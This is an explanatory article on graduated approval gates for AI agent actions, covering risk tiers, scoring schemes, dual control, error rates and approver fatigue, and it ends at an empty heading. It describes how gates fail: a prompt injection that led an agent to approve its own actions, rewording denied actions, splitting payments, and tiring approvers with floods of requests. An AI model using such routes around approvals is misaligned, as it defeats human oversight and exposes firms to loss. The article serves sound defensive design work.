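# Graduated Approval Gates for AI Agent Actions

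## What a graduated approval gate is

A graduated approval gate is a control that requires stronger permission for an AI agent's action the more harm the action could do. Low-risk actions run immediately, while riskier ones wait for an automated check, one person's approval, or approval from several people. Some form of approval request is now common in commercial products. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found approval requests in 15 of the 21 working agent systems they examined.

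Permissions are graded because agents can request approval too often for anyone to weigh each request properly while doing other work. Wang and colleagues point out that a single programming task can trigger dozens of approval prompts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) starts from the same problem and recommends human decisions at selected points, depending on the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity.

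An AI agent is software in which a language model, a program trained to produce text, plans a series of steps towards a user's goal and carries them out. Because the model can only produce text by itself, it affects anything else by writing a tool call, a structured request that names a program and its inputs. For example, a tool call to send an email would include an address and a message. Other software reads the request and runs the program. An approval gate operates after the model makes the request and before the program runs.

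Because of that position, the gate works whether or not the model complies. A firm could instead write "always ask before paying" into the agent's instructions, but the agent may lose track of the instruction or an attacker may get the agent to ignore it. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's regulator for digital media and communications, therefore advises firms to enforce human approval in the surrounding system where they can.

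### Four actions by one office agent

Suppose a trading company uses an agent to answer customers and pay supplier invoices, and one morning the agent proposes four actions. Before each action, the gate estimates how much harm the action could do (the consequence estimate) and assigns it a tier. Each tier has its own rule about who must approve the action.

| Action | Consequence estimate | Tier | Approver | Record kept |
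|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a customer's order file | Changes nothing; could expose personal data | Allow | A written rule | File, time, task |
| Edit a draft reply | One document; the old version is a click away | Allow and notify | A written rule; the draft's owner gets a notice | Both versions of the text |
| Email the reply to the customer | One outside reader; nobody can recall the message | Ask one person | The account manager | Exact text and address; who approved, when and why |
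| Pay a supplier €40,000 | A large sum; recovery depends on the recipient | Ask several people | One person in purchasing, one in finance | Account, amount, invoice; both approvals with times and reasons |

A graduated gate usually lets agents read without approval. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform where agents help scientists run computing jobs and can read logs and documentation without asking. The company might still put its payroll files in a higher tier, because an agent can leak a file without editing it.

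*PegasusAI Studio* lets the agent edit files in the user's own project folders without a prompt, but always requires one for edits elsewhere in the user's home directory. The second rule exists because some files there control what the agent may do, so an edit without a prompt could widen the agent's own permissions.

Unlike the draft, the email and the payment can't be reliably undone. IMDA lists both as irreversible actions, along with permanently deleting data. An action's size can also change its tier. One reply reaches one customer, but in an example from Microsoft's *Approval Workflows*, a tutorial for its agent-control software, an agent proposes a promotional email to 10,000 people. The promotional email uses the same tool as the reply, but its blast radius, the number of people an action can affect if it goes wrong, is 10,000 times larger.

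The payment goes through the longest procedure. The agent writes a tool call with the supplier's account, the amount and the invoice number. The gate finds a rule that payments above, say, €10,000 need approval from two people, suspends the call and sends both a request. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing company AWS, recommends that such a request show the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and what the agent has done so far.

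Once both people agree, the gate must check that the payment it releases is the one they saw. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents that run server systems, ties each approval to a hash of the tool and its inputs. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a text, and it changes if anything in the text changes. If somebody alters the account number after the approval, the hashes no longer match and the payment stops. The approval also expires, so the agent cannot reuse it next month. Some systems also require a threshold signature, a cryptographic signature that a set number of key holders must produce together.

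The company in the example should not choose the employee who gave the agent the task as one of the two approvers. Banks commonly require one user to enter a payment and a different user to release it; First National Bank Alaska's *What is dual control?* states this rule for wires and other electronic transfers. An agent usually works under an employee's account, so if that employee assigns the task and then approves the payment, the log will contain two entries even though only one person made the decision.

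### Answers, refusals and silence

A gate can handle an action in five ways: allow it, allow it and notify someone, ask one person, ask several people, or refuse it. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe the usual order of checking. The gate first applies refusal rules, which override everything else, and then rules that allow routine actions. It sends any remaining actions to a person. Sending an action to a stronger approver in this way is called escalation.

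Designs differ in how they treat actions that no rule covers. Under Huang and Zhou's order, an unlisted action goes to a person. IMDA suggests refusing it. The sample policy in Microsoft's tutorial allows it, so the agent can write files because no rule mentions writing files. That default is convenient in a tutorial but a poor choice for the trading company, where every newly installed tool would run unchecked until someone restricted it.

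The person who receives a request can often do more than approve or reject it. Some systems let the approver correct the action first, for instance by changing the amount. According to Wang and colleagues, it is more common to let the approver extend a yes to similar actions, either for the rest of the session or permanently. Each of these standing permissions enlarges the set of actions the agent can take without asking. Tencent's coding assistant CodeBuddy, one of the cases IMDA presents, limits them by ending permission to edit files when the session ends and by sending suspicious variants of a permitted command back to the user for approval.

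A rule or a person can refuse an agent's action. Microsoft's sample policy automatically blocks any attempt by an agent to delete a database, while a compliance officer reviews and rejects the email to 10,000 customers. Only the officer's refusal leaves a record naming someone who can explain it.

What the agent does after a rejection is a separate design choice. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a proposal for controlling agents in companies, rejection ends the operation. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can instead try another action. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second AI model that approves or denies Codex's riskier actions and gives a reason for each denial. After a denial, Codex found an acceptable alternative in more than half of cases. An agent that is given a reason might reword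 the same action until it passes. OpenAI stops the run after repeated denials to make this less likely.

If nobody answers a request within 300 seconds, Microsoft's example refuses it, on the principle that an unanswered request should never become an approval. AWS suggests passing the request to a second reviewer or falling back on a safe default. Refusal is the right default for the €40,000 payment, although it leaves the supplier unpaid if both approvers are on holiday.

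### Misses and false blocks

The unpaid supplier is an example of a false block, in which the gate stops a safe action. The opposite error is a miss, in which the gate lets a dangerous action through. Each has a rate:

- miss rate = dangerous actions allowed ÷ all dangerous actions
- false-block rate = safe actions stopped ÷ all safe actions

Lowering one error rate usually raises the other. For example, an automated approver might give each outgoing email a risk score from 0 to 100 and block everything above a threshold. At a threshold of 80, it might stop an email with a whole customer list attached but miss one that gives away a single confidential price. At 40, it would catch the price too, but it would also block many ordinary price quotes. Because the scores of safe and dangerous emails overlap, moving the threshold within that overlap reduces one kind of error and increases the other.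 Both rates fall together only when the approver gets better at telling the two groups apart, through more context or better judgement. Trębacz and colleagues found that stronger models in their tests were better both at spotting risk and at recognising what the user wanted.

In their tests, the reviewing model approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved, which puts the false-block rate near 0.9% if the users were right. They measured misses on artificial cases. The model missed 9.7% of the cases in which an agent went beyond its task, for example by weakening a security setting, and 0.7% of prompt injection attacks of three kinds, in which hostile instructions are hidden in material that the agent reads.

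Because dangerous actions are rare, most of a gate's refusals can be mistakes even when its false-block rate is low. Suppose that 5 requests in 1,000 are dangerous, and that the gate blocks 0.9% of safe actions and misses 9.7% of dangerous ones. For every 1,000 requests, it stops about 9 safe actions and 4 or 5 dangerous ones, so about two-thirds of its refusals are mistakes. It lets through about one dangerous action in every 2,000 requests.

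Sending every action to people for approval does not remove either error. AWS warns that it leads to rubber-stamping through approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as requests accumulate. A graduated gate can balance the two errors differently at each tier. A bad edit to a draft takes a minute to reverse, so the gate should hardly ever block draft edits. Paying a fraudster does far more harm than delaying a payment by an afternoon, so the company can accept many more false blocks on payments.

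### Sandboxes and later review

Two other controls often work alongside a gate. A sandbox is an enclosed environment that limits which files, networks and programs the agent can reach. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, part of the Codex documentation, describes it as a technical boundary, with a separate approval policy that determines when the agent must ask before crossing it. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 went to a reviewing model, which denied 7.

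A gate at the edge of a sandbox cannot monitor what happens inside, as Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge. A sandbox is a crude control for the office agent's payments because it can only allow or block access to the bank's payment system, and an agent that pays invoices needs that access. Spending caps help somewhat. Huang and Zhou class them with sandboxes as containment, which they recommend partly for actions that are harmless individually but harmful together. Splitting, in which several small steps add up to one large action, is one such case.

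Later review takes place after the action. Dayos, a Singapore automation company in IMDA's collection of cases, lets an agent handle about 60% of its internal IT requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. A reviewer audits a selection of these every two weeks. This is reasonable because Dayos can reverse every action in that group. An audit of the €40,000 payment might reveal a bad rule, but by then the money would be in someone else's account. Some reviews fall in between. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes systems in which the agent finishes its work and a person inspects the result before it becomes final, which makes the inspection a gate for the final step.

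### Origins in dual control

Requiring two people for a dangerous act is much older than AI agents. Banks call it dual control. Examiners from the FDIC, the US agency that insures bank deposits, check whether staff count cash shipments under dual control and whether two employees open the bags that customers leave in the night deposit box.

The US military applies a similar rule to nuclear weapons. The President and the Bomb's *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* summarises a 2013 regulation in which the rule is meant to prevent a person acting alone from mishandling a weapon, by mistake or on purpose. Crews may depart from it in an emergency that immediately threatens people or the weapon's security. The layout of missile silos also helps enforce the rule, because the launch keys are so far apart that one person cannot turn both in time, according to The President and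 the Bomb's *Two-man rule*. Computer scientists brought the principle into software in the 1970s under the name "separation of privilege".

The nuclear rule has little need of grading, since almost any error with a warhead could be grave. The office agent's work is closer to a bank teller's. In Microsoft's comparison, a teller accepts a cheque on the spot but calls a manager before wiring $50,000 overseas. The teller knows when to call, but a gate for agents has to make that distinction automatically, thousands of times. If it misclassifies a payment as a routine edit, the payment never reaches the two approvers, however careful they are.

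### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can show where to set a threshold, given how much harm each kind of error does, or prove that one key holder cannot forge a signature that requires two. But it relies on an assumption about how well the approver judges, and a tired manager may judge less well than assumed.

Experiments can test the assumption because the investigators plant the dangerous actions themselves and so know which ones the approver missed. Trębacz and colleagues needed artificial cases because OpenAI's everyday traffic contained too few dangerous ones. But planted dangers may be more frequent or more obvious than real ones.

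Usage records show how often and how quickly people approve requests at work and how many standing permissions they grant, but they seldom show which approved actions were dangerous. A careful person with a reliable agent might approve 99% of requests, but so might someone who has stopped reading them. IMDA advises firms to treat a low rejection rate as a possible sign of rubber-stamping.

Case reports from software deployment or payments can show step by step how a particular loss got past the controls, which proves that controls can fail that way. They are a poor guide to how often this happens, because firms rarely publish accounts of harmful actions that an approver stopped.

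## How the stakes of an action are classified

An action's consequences often have to be estimated from little more than the tool call and the task history. Some designers assign a fixed label to each type of action. Others compute a score from several properties, or describe tiers in words and let each organisation sort actions into them. A few also let the tier change with the agent's past behaviour.

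### Dimensions of consequence

Nearly every scheme considers reversibility, which depends on more than whether the software can undo an action. IMDA points out that a change can be hard to reverse because it creates obligations, as a contract or a sale does. Access to data is hard to classify because an administrator can withdraw it but can't take back what a person has already read. Dayos, the automation company in IMDA's collection, puts access requests in its fully reversible tier.

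Designers measure blast radius in different ways. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026), a questionnaire for rating a company's agents, uses three grades: one user, a team or department, and the whole organisation or the public. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for insuring losses caused by agents, counts the affected files or records on a logarithmic scale, so an increase from 10 to 100 matters as much as one from 100 to 1,000.

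The money at risk in a payment is easy to find because the tool call contains the amount. For most other actions, the amount at risk depends on whose system the agent is working in. Xu and colleagues assume average assets of $2,000 for a customer whose agent only looks things up and $250,000 for one whose agent handles finance, so the same database edit can have very different stakes.

The schemes differ most on sensitive data. ARC puts any agent that handles regulated data in its top tier, while Xu and colleagues score every read as zero, including reads of payroll data.

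Few schemes directly factor in whether the user requested the action. *AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025), a method for scoring agents' actions, includes consent as one dimension. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of code that creates files the user did not approve, which should require permission to run. An action the user requested is less likely to be a mistake, but the request doesn't reduce the damage if it is one. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the server" may not realise that this would delete the only copy of last year's accounts.

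The six schemes below all use reversibility, but they combine it with other dimensions in different ways.

| Scheme | What it rates | Other dimensions | How they combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozannar and colleagues | Each action | Safety, security, privacy, system state, effects on other people | Any one can require approval |
| Xu and colleagues | Each action, then the whole task | Blast radius, uncertainty, timing, traceability, money | Irreversibility multiplies a weighted sum; money enters afterwards |
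| Satta Chiris and Mishra | Each action | Consent, autonomy, privacy, knock-on effects, others as needed | Weighted average |
| Liu and colleagues | A whole agent | Blast radius, data sensitivity and nine more | One high score puts the agent in the top tier |
| AWS | Each type of action | Impact | High risk or irreversibility requires approval |
| IMDA | A whole use of an agent | Data sensitivity, outside access, tolerance for error and others | No formula |

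### Fixed labels

Magentic-UI is an experimental Microsoft assistant that browses the web, runs code and handles files. Its developers give each type of action one of three labels, which determine what happens next:

- **Never irreversible**, such as scrolling a page: the action runs immediately.
- **Always irreversible**, such as uploading a file: the user must approve it.
- **Maybe irreversible**, such as clicking a button: a language model decides whether the user must approve it.

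Clicking needs the middle label because a click might open a menu or place an order. The judging model receives the proposed action and the task history. It is instructed to check whether the action could be hard to undo or could affect safety, security, data, privacy, important system settings or other people. If any of these apply, or if the model is unsure, the user must approve the action.

This arrangement takes little compute because the judging model only considers unclear cases. It is also hard to manipulate in the cases that matter most, since an attacker who fools the judging model still can't upload anything without the user's approval. The weak point is a mistaken "never" label, because nothing checks those actions again.

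Mozannar and colleagues tested the whole system rather than the accuracy of the labels. In a study with 12 people, six saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, while several wanted to approve payments. Two preferred more approval requests than strictly necessary. These differences suggest that one set of labels will not suit everyone.

The researchers also ran 24 attack scenarios in 2025, and none succeeded against the default settings. Those settings also included a sandbox, user approval of the agent's plans and a browser without saved passwords, so the result can't be credited to the labels alone. With the protections disabled, instructions hidden in web pages got the agent to log in to its own control page and approve its own actions. An approval gate therefore needs an approval page that the agent cannot reach. The paper reports no miss rate or false-block rate for the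 labels or the judging model.

### Numerical scores

Xu and colleagues give each type of action an irreversibility multiplier between 0 and 1:

| Action | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Read or search | 0.00 |
| Edit a file that keeps old versions | 0.10 |
| Delete something restorable | 0.70 |
| Send an email | 0.80 |
| Complete a payment | 0.90 |
| Delete permanently | 1.00 |

They multiply this number by a weighted sum of four other properties:

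action score = irreversibility × (blast radius + uncertainty + timing + traceability, each with its own weight)

In one worked example, an agent repairs a program that reads dates and then converts a live database. The conversion's other properties add up to 0.69, which is multiplied by 0.90 to give a score of 0.62. The repair scores 0.08, and the eight other steps, mostly reads, score zero. To rate the whole task, the method gives 60% of the weight to the average of the ten scores and 40% to the worst, so that the harmless steps don't hide the dangerous one. The task scores 0.29, which a formula translates into a 22% chance of a loss, or an expected loss of about $6,450 on the $29,200 at stake.

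Traceability means how clearly the logs would show that the agent caused a loss. It has half the weight in the score for financial tasks, which suits an insurer deciding whether to pay a claim. In an approval gate, it would wrongly give a payment whose harm is hard to trace a lower score than an equally harmful payment with clear logs. A company that uses the method for a gate should drop traceability from the score.

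The evidence that these scores predict trouble is weak. Xu and colleagues measured how well the score separated failures from successes in 5,000 records of coding tasks, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score reached 0.637, slightly below the 0.658 reached by a simple statistical model based only on which tools the agent had used. Xu and colleagues prefer their own score because customers and insurers can inspect the reasons behind it.

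They also compared their method with a fixed list on 1,000 coding records. Under the list, intervention was required whenever an agent deleted something, used a database or handled money. This led to intervention in 25.7% of tasks and left an average loss of $5,018 in the worst 5%. Intervening only when the estimated saving exceeded the cost lowered these figures to 18.8% and $3,069. But the losses are estimates from the same scoring method, so the comparison favours their method. An expert accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, but was checking answers already filled in. These results don't show how much money either approach would save a real company.

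In AURA, a language model scores an action from 0 to 1 on each dimension, taking into account circumstances such as an untrusted website. The method then takes a weighted average of the scores and rescales it to 0–100. Under Satta Chiris and Mishra's sample cut-offs, an action below 30 runs automatically, one between 30 and 60 gets a safeguard, and one above 60 goes to a person.

In the AURA paper's example, an agent is about to submit personal details to create an account on an untrusted site. The action scores 0.80 for consent, 0.72 for autonomy and 0.55 for reversibility, and its overall score is 58. The agent therefore has to confirm the email address with the user and verify the user's identity before submitting the form. This constructed case is the only test in the paper. The paper says that AURA reduces unintended registrations but gives no measurements.

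### One action under several schemes

Suppose the trading company's agent proposes deleting database backups more than 90 days old to free storage space. If a developer has labelled deletion "always irreversible", the gate requires a person's approval every time. A "maybe" label would probably have the same result, because the judging model reads a description of the action, cannot check whether another copy of the backups exists, and is instructed to require approval when in doubt.

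Xu and colleagues' method uses a multiplier of 0.70 if another copy exists and 1.00 if not. If we take the figure of 0.69 for the other properties from their database example, the deletion scores 0.48 with another copy and 0.69 without one.

The two cases differ much more in the money at stake. A mistaken deletion might cost $100 of somebody's time if another copy exists, but $35,000 if none does, which is the paper's assumed average asset value for a software company. The paper's default formula converts the two scores to loss probabilities of 47% and 76%. These are far too high for routine housekeeping, and the company would have to recalibrate the formula from its own records. Even so, the expected loss is only $47 in the first case, against about $26,500 in the second. If a review costs $80, the paper's figure for the same kind of customer, the gate should let the first deletion run and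 stop the second, whereas the fixed label stops both.

The tool call doesn't show whether another copy exists, which is the deciding fact. Xu and colleagues tell users to change the default multipliers where backups exist, but someone has to check that the other copy exists, contains the same data, can be restored, and can't also be deleted by the agent. A backup's age is also an unreliable guide to its value. If a fault has been corrupting the live database for two months, a 90-day-old backup may be the only good copy left. A gate that can't check these things should assume that the deletion is permanent. The fixed label is then the better choice, because an unnecessary approval request does far less harm than losing the last good backup.

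How a scheme combines its scores can matter as much as the scores. Suppose a user asked an agent to clean up some data, and the agent is about to delete the last copy. On AURA's dimensions, the action might score 1.0 for reversibility, 0.2 for autonomy, 0.1 each for consent and knock-on effects, and 0 for privacy. With equal weights, the total is 28 out of 100, which is low enough under AURA's sample cut-offs for the deletion to run automatically. AURA also calculates how unevenly the risk is spread, and Satta Chiris and Mishra recommend a closer look when a low average hides a high score, but their sample cut-offs use only the average.

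ARC avoids this problem because any single high score puts an agent in the top tier. A gate that applied the same rule to individual actions would catch the deletion. But the top tier fills up quickly. Liu and colleagues rated seven typical kinds of agent and put four in the top tier and none in the lowest. A gate that sorted actions this way would invite approval fatigue.

The rule also depends on raters getting every score right. In the same exercise, agents that buy goods and make payments received the lowest score for authority to act, which the questionnaire reserves for read-only or advisory tools. The highest score, for "full transaction execution authority", seems to fit them much better. Correcting that one score would move these agents from the middle tier to the top. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective. Their ratings are illustrations, and they have not tested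 whether the tiers predict harm.

### Tiers described in words

AWS's guidance on approval workflows sorts actions into three tiers instead of scoring them. Low-risk, reversible actions run without approval, medium-risk actions run and notify an operator, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for a person to approve them. The company deploying the agent decides what counts as low, medium or high risk and writes the tiers as rules that a gateway enforces before the agent can act. The guidance reports no test of the tiers.

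IMDA's framework asks companies to consider both how bad an error could be and how likely it is. Errors are more likely, for example, when the task is complex or the agent reads untrusted websites. This assessment helps a company decide whether to use an agent for a job at all. For individual actions, IMDA recommends human approval when the stakes are high, when the action is irreversible or unusual, or when the user has asked to be consulted. One of its examples of an unusual action is choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Giving each type of action a fixed label would miss this case, because choosing a route is usually routine.

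Dayos, for example, sorted IT requests into three tiers by scoring each type on the severity of a mistake, reversibility, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of requests alone. Another 30%, such as corrections to the links between business systems, need an engineer's approval. The agent may not act on the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

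The agent itself judges each request's urgency and complexity, so it could send a request it misunderstands to the wrong tier. Dayos replaced its old ticketing system in 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees, but the case study gives no error rate for any tier.

### Tiers that change with the agent's record

Some designs give an agent more freedom as it gains experience. In AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, every new agent starts with permission only to read and list. The system scores the agent's latest 50 actions from 0 to 100. Accuracy counts for 25% of the score; safety, consistency and compliance for 20% each; and efficiency for 15%.

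| Score | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| 0–40 | Read and list |
| 41–70 | Write, with human approval for high-risk actions |
| 71–90 | Execute and modify; the system flags anomalies for review |
| 91–100 | Everything, with checks only afterwards |

To move up, an agent must stay at least 5 points above the bottom of the next range for all 50 actions, so full access requires a score of at least 96. The agent moves down immediately if its safety score falls below a separate minimum or if the system detects a prompt injection.

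A good record is a reason to expect fewer mistakes, but it does not make any particular mistake less harmful. Fifty actions is also a short record, since an agent that makes a serious mistake in 2% of its actions has a 36% chance of completing 50 without one. If most of those actions were edits to drafts, they are little evidence of how it handles payments. The trading company's €40,000 payment would still go out without approval in AWS's top tier. The company should keep its two approvers for such payments, however well the agent has performed. AWS describes the design but reports no results from its use.

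*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026), a coding agent that learns when to consult its user, takes account of where in the code it is working. A statistical model assesses each proposed action on 13 features, including its size, its blast radius and the user's earlier approvals and denials. The most trusted actions run silently, others run but appear in a summary, and the least trusted wait for the user. After the user approves five changes to a minor file, Hedwig is less likely to request approval for later changes to it. The user can also prohibit actions outright or withdraw trust from one area. Hedwig does not yet consider reversibility, so a familiar kind of change could run without approval even if it were hard to undo.

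Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig with invented approval histories and 11 code changes. With a cautious developer's history, it asked for approval six times, including all four times a separate AI judge considered it necessary. With a permissive developer's history, it asked four times, none of which the judge considered necessary. They ran each condition once and have not yet studied real users. The test shows that Hedwig adjusts to past decisions, but it doesn't show whether those decisions were good.

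### Approvals given without reading

If people approve requests without reading them, a system that learns from approvals may overrate the agent's reliability. If a careful reviewer catches every mistake, an agent that is wrong 2% of the time will get five approvals in a row about 90% of the time, while one that is wrong 30% of the time will do so only about 17% of the time. Five approvals from this reviewer are therefore good evidence that the agent is the more reliable one. If the reviewer approves everything, both agents will always get five approvals, so the approvals provide no evidence of either agent's reliability.

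When a user approves at least 90% of actions, Hedwig infers that the user wants fewer requests. But such a high approval rate could also mean that the user is rubber-stamping, which IMDA warns about. The permissive developer in Hedwig's test approved 19 of 20 actions, which fits either explanation. Hedwig records how carefully users review changes, but Shukla and colleagues describe no rule that gives hasty approvals less weight. AURA has the same weakness, since a user who consistently approves account sign-ups can lead it to stop requesting approval for low-risk ones.

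The problem is smaller in AWS's graduated design because approvals do not directly raise the agent's score. Rejections limit the safety part of the score, so if operators reject 30% of proposed actions, that part cannot exceed 70. A reviewer who never rejects anything removes that limit. Even when the limit applies, its effect on the total is small. An agent with a safety score of 70 and perfect marks for everything else would still score 94, which is inside the top range, though 70 might fall below the separate safety minimum, for which AWS gives no figure.

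AWS's design also collects evidence that does not depend on the reviewer. It mixes artificial test cases into the agent's work and checks whether the agent uses the right tools in the right order. These tests can continue after the agent reaches the top tier, where nobody approves its actions. The trading company could add later audits and follow IMDA's advice to track how long people take over each request. An approval given in two seconds should not count toward giving an agent more freedom, although a slow approval does not prove that anybody read the request.

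## When asking is worth the reviewer's attention

An approval from someone who hasn't read the request costs time and prevents nothing. Whether a gate should ask therefore depends on the approver as well as on the action. The calculation needs four numbers:

- p, the probability that the action is harmful
- L, the loss if a harmful action goes ahead
- d, the catch rate, or the chance that the approver stops a harmful action (1 minus the miss rate)
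- c, the cost of one review

Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. A review prevents a share d of that loss, so asking pays when

p × d × L > c

Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful and a review takes $2 of somebody's time. If the approver catches 80% of harmful actions, a review is worth its cost once the possible loss exceeds $2 ÷ (0.001 × 0.8) = $2,500. If the approver catches only 13.6%, a rate researchers measured in an experiment with human approvers, the break-even loss rises to about $14,700. A company that assumes 80% when the rate is really 13.6% will lose money on every type of review where the possible loss is between $2,500 and $14,700. Above $14,700, reviews are worth their cost, but the approver still misses most harmful actions, so improving the approver matters more than reducing the number of requests.

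A review also delays the action, and the approver sometimes stops a safe one. With these costs included, asking pays when

p × d × L > c + w + (1 − p) × f × B

Here w is the cost of waiting, f is the false-block rate and B is the cost of stopping a safe action. If waiting costs $3 and the approver wrongly stops 1% of safe actions at a cost of $50 each, the right-hand side rises from $2 to about $5.50. The break-even loss becomes about $6,900 at a catch rate of 80% and $40,400 at 13.6%.

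The simple version of the rule also shows when to add a second approver, who can only catch what the first one missed. If each catches 80% independently, the second review prevents an expected loss of 0.001 × 0.2 × 0.8 × L, which exceeds $2 once L exceeds $12,500. With the same figures in euros, the trading company's €10,000 threshold for two approvers is roughly right. But two people who look at the same forged invoice will tend to make the same mistake, and then the second review prevents much less loss.

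The probability that an action is harmful, p, is the hardest number to estimate because harmful actions are rare. A company that has made 1,000 payments without a harmful one can't tell whether the true rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, and the break-even loss is ten times as high in the second case.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

This kind of calculation is older than AI agents. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied decision theory to LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's incoming email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted help with a given message, then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar without asking.

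Horvitz gives each option one value if the user wants the service and another if not. The expected value of an option is the average of the two, weighted by how likely each case is. The figures below are invented to show how this works:

| Option | Value if the user wants the service | Value if not |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Act | 1.0 | 0.0 |

With these values, doing nothing is best when the probability is below 25%, asking is best between 25% and 89%, and acting is best above 89%. The upper threshold depends on how much worse an unwanted action is than an unwanted question. If that gap were ten times as large, the threshold would rise to about 99%. An agent should therefore ask before many irreversible actions, even when it has probably understood the user.

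How disruptive an interruption is also depends on its timing. Horvitz found that people took longer to be ready to schedule anything when a message was long, so LookOut waited longer before making an offer. If the user ignored the offer, LookOut withdrew it. An approval gate could likewise hold a non-urgent request until the approver finishes their current task.

Horvitz's account has no term for the user answering wrongly. That is reasonable for LookOut, since people know whether they want a meeting in their calendar. A reviewer may not know whether a server command is safe, so the rule for approval gates needs a catch rate.

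### Approvers who tire

The catch rate can fall as requests accumulate. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) uses a study of radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of cases they correctly recalled for further tests fell from 78% to 66% over 100 continuous readings. In the example above, a drop of that size would raise the break-even loss from about $2,600 to $3,000.

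Fatigue can increase false blocks too. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning but only 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues also identified nine people whose accuracy at labelling pictures fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of a session. Mou and colleagues selected these nine for their decline, so the result doesn't show how common it is.

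Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated an approver who tires much faster. The formula for the catch rate is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where ℓ is the number of requests so far and C is the approver's capacity. The approver catches everything up to C requests, then loses 2 percentage points with each further request until the catch rate reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, the catch rate is 100% at the 25th request, 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onward.

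Turan applied the formula to 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as installing a package or running a disguised command to delete files. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score, and every action at or above a threshold went to the approver. A dangerous action could get through because its score was too low or because the tired approver missed it. Lowering the threshold lets fewer dangerous actions skip review but sends the approver more requests.

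| Approver's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan also looked for the best policy when the approver doesn't tire, counting a catastrophic action that runs unreviewed as 50 times as bad as a needless request. At that ratio, asking is worthwhile once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 2%. The best policy was to escalate almost everything, and asking less is better only if the approver tires.

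No human approver took part, and the result comes from the assumed catch-rate curve. If the catch rate stayed at 100%, escalating everything would stop every dangerous action. Instead, each request past the approver's capacity lowers the catch rate by 2 percentage points, about 17 times the radiologists' average loss per reading. A gentler slope would move the best share of actions to escalate closer to 100%. People who answer prompts while doing other work might tire faster than radiologists, but Turan has no data on this and calls for a study with real approvers.

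The percentages also depend on an unusual list of actions. Turan counted 83 of the 125 as dangerous, including 52 that only needed approval. Even a perfect filter that escalated only those 83 would let more than a third of them through at a capacity of 25, because one approver can't handle so many. Dangerous actions are much rarer in ordinary work, which makes escalating everything look worse. If an agent proposed 1,000 actions with a few dangerous ones spread evenly among them, the same formula would give a miss rate of 76%.

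If requests tire the approver, the cost of each one includes the harm that the approver later misses because of it. Suppose one more request lowers the catch rate by 2 percentage points for the next 20 requests, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $10,000 loss. The added expected loss is 20 × 0.001 × 0.02 × $10,000 = $4. The $2 review then costs $6, and the break-even loss at a catch rate of 80% rises from $2,500 to $7,500.

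An attacker could tire the approver on purpose. Turan simulated a malicious action hidden behind a stream of harmless ones, again with a capacity of 25. When the gate escalated 88% of the harmless actions, 50 of them got the malicious action approved 40% of the time. When it escalated 26%, the attack failed until the stream reached about 100 actions, but by 250 it succeeded about 80% of the time. This comparison assumes that the gate always escalates the malicious action. A gate that escalates less often is also more likely to let a malicious action run without approval, so the 26% setting may be less safe than these results suggest.

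### Disagreement about what is dangerous

Turan labelled all 125 actions alone, marking 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. To see whether others might disagree, Turan had a language model label them again in three roles: a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one who is strict about compliance. Turan measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

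κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Turan's kappa was 0.52, which researchers usually call moderate agreement. Pairs of raters would get that kappa if they agreed on 68% of actions and chance would give 34%. The pragmatic role labelled 87 actions safe and the cautious role only 45. The majority label matched Turan's own for 74% of actions.

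Telling a model to be cautious or pragmatic creates some of this disagreement by design, so the figure doesn't reliably show how much human experts would differ. People can also disagree without anyone being wrong. Two teams might agree that a software change has a 1-in-1,000 chance of taking down a website, but an outage might cost one $1,000 and the other $10,000. If a review costs $2 and catches 80% of bad changes, only the team that stands to lose $10,000 should ask for one.

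### Learning to defer

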